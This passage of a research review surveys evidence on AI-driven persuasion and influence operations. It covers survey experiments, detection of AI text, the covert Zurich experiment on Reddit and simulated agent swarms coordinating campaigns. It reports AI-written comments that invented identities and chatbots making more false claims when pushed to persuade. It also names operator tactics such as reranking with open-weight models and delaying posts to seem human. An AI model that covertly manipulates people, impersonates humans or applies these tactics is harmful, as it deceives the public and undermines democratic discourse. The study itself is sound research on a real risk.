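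AI-written messages could add more to a conventional bot network, because its template posts contain a slogan and no argument. If the slogan persuades nobody, the gain is the full effect of an AI message, which on policy issues averaged between about two and six points in the studies by Bai's and Hackenburg's teams. Seeing a slogan many times may have some effect, so the gain could be smaller.

Operators who write in a foreign language should also benefit from AI, though perhaps not mainly through persuasion. The Russian and Iranian articles contained typing and grammatical errors, and only about half of the readers thought them well written. GPT-3's articles scored at least as well on writing quality and on whether readers took the author for a native English speaker. In the British study, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take someone for a native speaker. But the original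 propaganda raised agreement by 23 points despite its errors, because people in a survey read to the end. On social media, they might scroll past clumsy English or report the account. Fluent text may therefore help more with r, the number of people reached, and s, the share of accounts that survive, than with p.

AI help can also make a set of fake people less convincing. Röttger and colleagues found that it made writers seem better educated, richer and more alike. That suits an invented policy expert, but not an operation trying to pass off 50 accounts as 50 different neighbours.

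### Whether readers recognise AI text

Even old models could write messages that passed for human. In one of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the human messages. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, 697 people in five countries could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false claims when GPT-3 had written them, according to the summary of the experiment in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

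*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. In 17 of them, the researchers had no confidence that people did better than chance. In one study of conversations, people were about 85% accurate, but they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI chatbot.

Readers may have some ability to detect AI in current text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 43% of the posts that AI had altered and mistook only about 22% of the human posts for AI, so they were roughly twice as likely to suspect a post if AI had altered it. A single post gives a reader little evidence, but someone who follows an account for months sees hundreds. However, unlike these participants, people scrolling through a feed are not usually looking for signs of AI.

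Knowing that AI wrote a message may not protect people from its argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that policy messages were as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Readers can still judge a labelled argument on its merits, but if they discover that a friendly bus driver is software, they also learn that his experiences were invented. The study did not test how people react to that discovery.

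### From a survey to a feed

Survey participants read a 200-word text from start to finish and answer questions straight afterwards, whereas someone on social media may glance at the same text for a second, see a reply that contradicts it, and forget both within hours.

Chatbots can be much less persuasive in everyday use than in survey experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an AI assistant that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single persuasive conversation inside a survey moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The assistant rarely had a chance to raise basic income, and 40% of its users never had a conversation in which it did. Social media posts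 also have little chance to persuade people who scroll past them.

Chen and colleagues' experts gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements. At that rate, the 1.4-point advantage in the British study would shrink to about 0.2 points for each person who saw the message.

Stated opinions may also be a poor guide to which messages get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. However, one study compared only 15 combinations of model and approach, and the other only eight strategies, so a moderate link between changing opinions and gaining signatures could have gone undetected.

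As with the vaccine posts on Facebook, reach can easily outweigh differences of this size. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, notes that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. Better writing would therefore help most if it also made posts spread. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports a link between AI writing and engagement, but people who use AI to write posts may also be more eager to find an audience.

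The strongest evidence from outside a survey that AI is more persuasive than people comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling the users. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that about 17% of the AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. That put the AI ahead of 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. The researchers said that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was involved.

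Tailoring added little here too. When the software inferred the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from earlier posts, the rate rose only to 18%. The rate was just 9% for a model trained on the forum's own successful comments to write like a member. That lower rate counts against the idea that blending into a community makes an account more persuasive, at least in a forum that rewards arguments.

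The comparison with human commenters was uneven. For each comment, the software produced 16 drafts and a model chose the best. The analysis also excluded more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted. The AI also lied about its identity. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, to gain authority. Most ordinary users presumably don't invent a past to win an argument, but a troll farm employee would, so the AI's advantage over a troll farm is probably smaller than the gap between 17% and 3% suggests.

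The setting was also unusually favourable to persuasion. Each comment answered an argument made by someone who had asked for replies and was likely to read them. An influence operation that posts into an ordinary feed has no such argument to answer and no reader who asked for a reply.

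## Does conversation make AI more persuasive?

Unlike a scripted bot, a language model can respond to what a stranger says. Troll farm employees can too, so a model improves on them only if it argues better or holds many more conversations at once.

Experiments on conversation work like those on single messages, except that people exchange written messages with a chatbot told to argue for one side, while a control group chats about something unrelated. Most report the average change in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

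### Conversation compared with a fixed message

The largest test comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments that covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced.

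A 200-word message moved participants' opinions by about seven points, while a conversation moved other participants' opinions by about ten. The conversation's effect was larger by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, reported that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The study by Hackenburg's team is the better guide because it was much larger, with enough participants to measure a difference of three points precisely.

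It is less clear that the extra three points came from adapting to the person. The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The chatbot had more time and room for arguments, as well as the chance to respond to objections. To separate the effect of adapting from that of the added time and arguments, a study would need to compare the conversation with a fixed text that is as long and makes as many arguments.

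Conversation can also reach fewer people, because some who would read a message won't agree to talk. If a message has an effect of seven points and a conversation ten, an operator who must choose one should choose conversation only if more than seven in ten of the people who would have read the message agree to talk. An agent can do both by posting to everyone and talking to those who reply, but then the conversations add three points for the people who reply and nothing for the rest.

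### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied how they chose, trained and instructed the models. The effects differed considerably.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of the version from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
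| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Further training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open-weight models) | 0.3, not significant |

Adapting to personal information had little effect on persuasion. In some versions the model knew the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in others it also knew details such as their age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. An agent that keeps notes on a stranger's opinions, as in the bus driver example, may use them to keep the conversation going or to stay in character, but the notes would probably make its arguments only slightly more persuasive.

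Facts mattered much more. The most effective of eight instructions was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Simply instructing the AI to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that political campaigners use: reframing an issue in the other side's moral terms and asking people sympathetically about their own experience. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions the researchers tested.

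The most worrying result for influence operations may be how persuasive small models can be. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, moved opinions by about six points. When a second model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, this rose to about nine points, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a system without any AI company seeing it.

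Building the second model would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. An influence operation can see likes and replies but not survey answers, so it would have to pay for a similar study or get someone else's data. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind much of this research, does not allow its researchers to share most transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

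### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate. The researchers used a model with web access to rate 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. They checked the model against professional fact-checkers. But the chatbots were less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When GPT-4o (March 2025) was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

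The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. In one condition, a model told to make up information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suggests in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

The evidence so far is against Simon and Altay's argument that models may persuade mainly by supplying accurate facts, which would make them worse at promoting false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and how many of a persuader's claims were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. An operator therefore gains nothing by having an agent lie when the truth would serve as well, but probably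 loses little if the agent gets its facts wrong.

### Candidates in three national elections

Arguments about policy may be easier to win than arguments about candidates. In a 2025 *Nature* study, a team led by Hause Lin tested arguments about candidates, using chatbots that each promoted one side in a national election. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

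About two months before the American election, 2,306 people took part. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

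Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that chatbots shifted opinion more on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, which about 500 people discussed, than in any of the three national elections. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a few messages from a chatbot could add little. This is one more reason to expect covert operations to do best in local contests and on obscure issues, which is also where most new operations would appear if the labour argument is right.

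Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that these conversations lasted only three rounds of messages, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They add that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening supporters' views. Here too, most of the effect came from facts, and a chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using them. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts.

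### Debates with personal information

One experiment suggests that personal information can make AI much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans take part in ten-minute written debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

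When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, it raised the odds that they would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such information. When GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

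Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more, so its advantage did not come from length. GPT-4 may have chosen arguments that suited its opponent better, though the researchers found no clear difference in style between the debates with and without personal information.

However, the estimate is imprecise. The true advantage over a human opponent could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, and the gap between GPT-4 with and without personal information only just reached statistical significance. Arguing for an assigned side also tends to convince people of it, and participants in the other three conditions moved, on average, further towards the side they had argued. GPT-4's success therefore came partly from preventing this shift, which an influence operation doesn't usually need to do. In the much larger British experiments,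 personal information added less than half a point, in line with what Hackenburg and Margetts found for single messages. The best estimate is therefore that personal information adds a little, perhaps more in formal debates. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only right after the debate, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Troll farm employees are paid to argue, so comparing AI with skilled persuaders is more useful than comparing it with ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

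The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders, in order of increasing skill. The first was 132 ordinary people, the second was 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had a say in which issues they argued, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fourth group was 19 professional fundraisers, who had typically held around 10,000 doorstep or street conversations.

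| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters had eight hours to talk to the chatbot that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they came closer to the chatbot's persuasiveness but did not match it. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the chatbot's average.

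Most of the chatbot's lead came from how fast it could write. It answered in less than a second with messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the chatbot wait and write as briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and that number predicted persuasion for both humans and AI. The chatbot's lead may therefore have come more from the amount of information it gave than from responding to what people said.

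That limits what a covert account can use. If a supposed bus driver answered within a second with 300 words of statistics about fuel taxes, most people would realise something was wrong. People found the slower chatbot more human. On a chat app, an agent that has to pass for a person would therefore lose about a quarter of its persuasiveness. It would lose less on a discussion forum, where long comments are normal and readers don't know how long they took to write.

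Even at human speed, the chatbot matched coached champions and was about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. We do not know where troll farm employees would rank. They get practice every day, but the pay and workloads that Musser collected do not suggest that they are as good as world champions. If they are about as good as the fundraisers, an agent that writes like a person would be around three points more persuasive in each conversation. The experiment also disadvantaged the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing before their partner had finished, both of which troll farm employees can do.

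An employee could also get most of this advantage by pasting in a chatbot's replies, without an autonomous agent. An agent lets an operation hold more conversations. The median conversation in the first three experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, an employee handling one conversation at a time could complete about 34 in an eight-hour shift. Software can hold thousands at once if enough people want to talk.

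### Actions as well as opinions

Conversations can also get people to act, at least when the action is easy. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots argue for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are percentages of people, unlike most results in this field.

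The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but gained signatures mostly among people who already supported the cause. Facts, which were effective at changing opinions, worked least well for gaining signatures. A mixture of techniques, such as asking for a small commitment first and helping people plan when they would act, worked best. An operation that wants a crowd at a protest needs to mobilize supporters more than it needs to change minds, so studies that measure only opinions may underestimate what such an operation could do with agents.

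AI also raised donations more than human experts did. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give any part of an unexpected £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. However, persuading someone to donate part of a small bonus is very different from changing their vote.

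### How long the effects last

The effects fade, but not completely within a month. About a third of the shift in candidate preference remained by then in the American experiment, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained in the British one.

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The chatbots still had a significant lead over humans, but it had shrunk to 1.5 points. After four and a half months, neither the chatbot nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations.

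An operation would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before a vote, or to keep talking to them. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, a question central to the idea of agents that stay in a community for years.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part, but University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without asking the forum's users for consent. Their accounts did much better than human commenters at earning "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds.

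*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, describes the accounts as "semi-automated". Software picked suitable posts and wrote the replies, but a researcher reviewed every comment before it went online, so the operation was AI-assisted, not autonomous. The software waited around 15 minutes before posting so that the accounts would not seem implausibly fast. Altogether, the accounts earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

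The experiment involved very little conversation, though it is often cited as evidence about it. The public archive holds 1,532 comments on 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion received a single comment. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a higher total of 1,783, which is still fewer than 1.2 comments per discussion. The accounts answered an argument someone had already written and seldom had to deal with the reply. They still adapted to a person once, which a scripted bot cannot do.

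Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 analysis of the archive found that, besides the 43% of comments that claimed an identity for the writer, 46% referred to an identity of the person they were answering, such as their age, religion or politics. About 93% contained open disagreement or correction. Three quarters cited outside authorities such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the software did not have. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority, and that agreement and disagreement were about equally common.

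These habits might help investigators recognise AI comments, but they do not explain why the comments worked. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas, and the archive does not record which version of the software wrote each comment. They used a language model to label the comments, and checked its labelling most carefully for reasoning errors and less carefully for claims of identity and authority. They took their figures for human comments from other studies rather than from the same discussions.

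The experiment was already over when the protests began, although some reports say the protests stopped it. Jaidka and Ahmed write that the researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and that the moderators informed users on 26 April. The protests did end the plan to publish, and the paper was withdrawn from circulation. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Critics objected above all that users had not given informed consent, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Other universities are unlikely to approve a similar test after that reaction, so better evidence on covert conversation may have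 to come from real operations.

The experiment also did not follow up with users to see what they thought later. A delta is a public acknowledgement, and in a forum devoted to open-mindedness it may be partly a courtesy. Some deltas may have come from bots, since the researchers could not check whether other accounts were automated.

### Would people talk without being paid?

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay object that researchers pay people to hold these conversations. In most of the studies, participants also knew they were talking to an AI, unlike the targets of a covert operation.

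Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to whether people are persuaded. The British and American participants in the studies by Hackenburg's and Lin's teams knew, and the chatbots still persuaded them. In the comparison with human experts, the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human, and the effects were at least as large. Waldron also describes an experiment in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even if they took it for a human expert. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, about three quarters of GPT-4's opponents recognised it as an AI, and those who believed they faced an AI moved further towards its view. That might be because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing, or because people took good arguments as a sign of AI. An agent does not seem to need to pass for human to persuade people, though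 it may need to do so to get into the conversation.

The more serious problem is that participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that theirs could have left after two turns with full pay, yet stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people find such conversations interesting once they have started, but it is little evidence of whether they would start one without pay, or continue when they could look at something else on their phones. Chen and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a Facebook advertisement, which drew fewer than 1% of the people who saw it into even a brief conversation.

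The most direct test of the objection is an eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. An assistant's covert arguments about universal basic income had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers paid 3,160 people to use the assistant for everyday tasks in at least ten conversations a week, but let them choose the topics. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen it because it relates to jobs and money and had added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Questions about abortion, by comparison, made up 0.04% of conversations.

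The covert argument's small effect was only partly due to how rarely the assistant made it. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one. A similar instruction changed opinions about social media when the researchers paid people to discuss that subject. Subtlety and persuasiveness seem to conflict, because people can notice an argument that is long enough to persuade them.

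Although the mentions were short, people with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than others to say that their assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

These results apply only partly to fake accounts. An assistant has to wait until its user mentions a suitable subject, whereas a fake account can search for people who are already arguing about it, which removes much of the rarity problem. The account can also argue openly, because people expect strangers on social media to have opinions. But people consult an assistant because they want its help, and they have no such reason to answer a stranger. Many replies under a post get no response. None of these studies measured how often people answer an unknown account, or for how many turns, though this may matter more to an operation than anything the persuasion experiments did measure.

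When an agent argues with someone in public, other people also read the exchange. The agent adapts its arguments only to the person it is replying to. Everyone else reads a fixed text, so the evidence on single messages applies to them.

In the formula for an operation's effect, conversation raises p, the chance that a person changes their mind, and usually lowers r, the number of people each message reaches. In the experiments, talking with an AI clearly raised p, by about half compared with a fixed message and by somewhat less compared with a skilled human. The experiments barely measured the loss in r. An agent that befriends people over months might overcome their reluctance to talk, and one real operation has used an agent to impersonate an activist to his contacts. However, the human and AI persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to.

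### What AI companies test for

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is one of the dangerous abilities they should test for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and chose to rely on its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations.

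The case for testing how persuasive each version of a model is seems fairly strong. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared were seven months apart and probably about the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive and made far more inaccurate claims. OpenAI has not published what it changed in training. A company that doesn't measure persuasion could release a more persuasive model without knowing it.

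For influence operations, though, a company's own tests cover only part of the problem. Its usage rules and investigations apply only to people who use its service, not to an operator who runs a small open-weight model with a second model to choose its replies. That combination was already as persuasive as a leading commercial chatbot from 2024. Tests for manipulation in conversation also start only once somebody is talking to the model. Velez and colleagues argue that future tests should also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. A chatbot's developer could measure this from its own records, but only the social media platforms have the data for fake accounts.

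## Can groups of agents coordinate and adapt on their own?

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to work out as a group which messages succeed and which accounts have disappeared, share what they learn, and change the campaign without waiting for a human operator. This swarm argument requires more than an agent's ability to adapt to one person, such as by answering a stranger's objection.

Researchers mostly study this kind of coordination in simulated social networks. Reports on real operations provide less controlled evidence, but they show which decisions operators have been willing to leave to AI agents.

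### Ten operators with one hashtag

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small simulation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten accounts were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag initially given only to them. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these 40 sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

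Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, the software showed each account up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half chosen at random from the rest. The account could then post, comment, re-share or follow someone. It also had a memory of its past actions and of how others had responded to its posts.

The researchers ran three versions, which differed in what the operators knew:

1. **Common goal.** The operators knew the objective but not which other accounts shared it.
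2. **Known teammates.** They also had a list of the other operators' names.
3. **Collective decisions.** Every five rounds, the operators also received a summary of how their recent posts had performed, individually and as a group. Each operator made three recommendations. A separate agent merged these into a ranked list of five strategies and sent it to all ten.

No person intervened during a run. To measure coordination, the researchers counted how often the operators interacted with one another and compared what they wrote and which posts they re-shared. They measured impact by how the ordinary users responded.

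| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Possible links between operators that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in which posts operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
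| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Ten operators formed about 67 of the 90 possible one-way links when they didn't know who their teammates were, and about 80 when they did. Holding discussions did not increase that number. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who is on the same side produces almost as much coordination as planning together, so a campaign of this kind may not need a command structure.

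Some of that increase may have come from the operators following instructions rather than organising themselves. The paper says that they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says that the version with known teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the prompt.

The operators also coordinated heavily before they knew about each other. They had the same model, goal and hashtag, so they wrote very similar posts, and a post that already carried the hashtag was an obvious choice to re-share. A conventional bot network achieves the same result with a rule that every account reposts the others.

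The similarity of the agents' posts would be a problem on a real platform. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users' posts, and became slightly more alike as coordination increased. Schroeder and colleagues expect each account in a swarm to have its own voice, but these agents sounded alike. Someone running the agents could tell them to vary their style, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would still coordinate as closely.

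The best evidence on learning comes from comparing the second and third versions, because the group reviewed its results only in the third. In that version, ordinary users re-shared operators' posts about 17% more often, but they did not comment more and the operators' audience was no more diverse. The agents had agreed on sensible but generic strategies, such as boosting already popular posts, keeping messages consistent and approaching receptive users. The goal and the hashtag were fixed throughout.

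Even that modest gain is uncertain, because the researchers ran each version only three times. They report strong statistical significance for the similarity of posts and the overlap in re-sharing, but they treated every pair of posts or accounts as a separate observation, even though the pairs all came from the same few runs.

### Larger and more competitive simulations

In *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), some of the researchers behind the swarm argument later built a much larger simulation, with 1,000 operator agents among 10,000 simulated civilians. A manager agent, which never posts, reads progress reports and sends the operators private guidance. The campaign moves through ten phases, starting with a study of the audience. In a late phase called adaptation, the manager can revise its guidance and send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

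The researchers paired each run with one in which the same civilians interacted without operators, and repeated each experiment 13 times. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

These shifts were consistent across runs, but their size depends on a formula the researchers chose. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. The software multiplies that rating by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and a preset rate at which opinions change. Doubling that rate would roughly double the effect. Olejnik and colleagues say their results do not estimate real persuasion.

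The simulation also can't show whether adapting helped, because the researchers did not run a version with operators but no manager. Its main achievement is the technical one of carrying a campaign through all its phases in one run with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians. That campaign was centrally directed, however, whereas Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to need little central direction.

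In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) used a smaller simulation to test whether several accounts are more convincing than one. They ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models. In each trial, 12 agents discussed a question such as whether platforms should label AI content. In some trials, one hostile account tried to sway them, and in others, four accounts made the same case in their own words. The agents saw the same number of hostile posts whether there was one hostile account or four.

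Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts did better by 0.06 points with the smaller models, and one account did better by 0.04 points with the larger models. Both differences could be due to chance. This suggests that any advantage a coordinated network has may come from its greater reach, at least when the audience consists of language models. But this is a weak test of fabricated consensus. Only one in five posts in an agent's feed was hostile, so the hostile view never looked like the majority opinion.

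*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) studies competition instead of a coordinated campaign. Two candidate agents competed for the votes of 16 voter agents, which ran on eight different models. Every agent kept a diary, and another agent invented news, including scandals about whichever candidate was leading. Across 11 runs, the agents used nearly all of 25 persuasion techniques, although their instructions did not mention them. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections in one set of runs but only two of six in another, where the agents' randomly generated backgrounds varied, so its early success may have been luck.

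Without being programmed to, the voters in *ElecTwit* also developed an odd collective habit of demanding proof in "ink", meaning in writing. This fits Schroeder and colleagues' suggestion that groups of agents may develop their own norms. An operator might not want that to happen, because a hundred supposedly unrelated citizens who all started asking for ink would attract attention.

### When the audience is also made of language models

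In all of these simulations, language models also play the people being influenced. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can stand in for people. They recruited Americans for four-person discussions on 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each participant privately rated their opinion, wrote posts, chatted with the other three in turn, and rated their opinion again. The final data covered 2,788 people in 697 groups. The researchers then gave language models the participants' backgrounds and starting opinions and had the models hold the discussions.

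The models' opinions converged much more than those of the people they imitated. Training smaller models on the human discussions reduced the gap but did not make them change their minds the way people do. Chuang and colleagues describe the models as too sensitive to the opinions of others. A simulated audience may therefore exaggerate what a coordinated network can achieve. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, for example, more than 80% of the sympathetic users had adopted the campaign hashtag after seeing only ten of the operators' posts.

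Simulated voters may also lack the loyalties that make real voters hard to persuade. In *ElecTwit*, the political views Bao assigned to voters seemed to have little effect on how they voted, though he notes he would need more runs to be sure.

Small choices in how researchers describe the agents can also change the results. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the hashtag simulation, tested pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation fell from 98% to 23% when the same personality was written in more descriptive rather than plain wording. With a DeepSeek model, changing the format of the personality shifted cooperation by at most eight percentage points. For three of the four model families,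 the wording mattered more when two agents played each other than when one played against a fixed strategy, so interaction magnified the effect.

The hashtag experiment used one model and one set of prompts, so its results might be quite different with others. This instability would also be a problem for a real operator, because rewriting a persona file could change how the whole network behaves.

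The simulations also assume that operators can easily reach people. Operators made up a fifth of all accounts in the hashtag experiment and about one in eleven in *IO Factory*, where roughly half of the civilians interacted with them. In the study by Eady and colleagues, however, posts from the Internet Research Agency were only a small part of the average user's feed. In the formula for an operation's effect, these simulations start with a large r, the number of real people each message reaches.

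The simulation may also understate a swarm's influence. Usman and Williamson point out that their agents have no emotions or long-term relationships. If a swarm's main strength were befriending people over months, such a simulation would not capture it.

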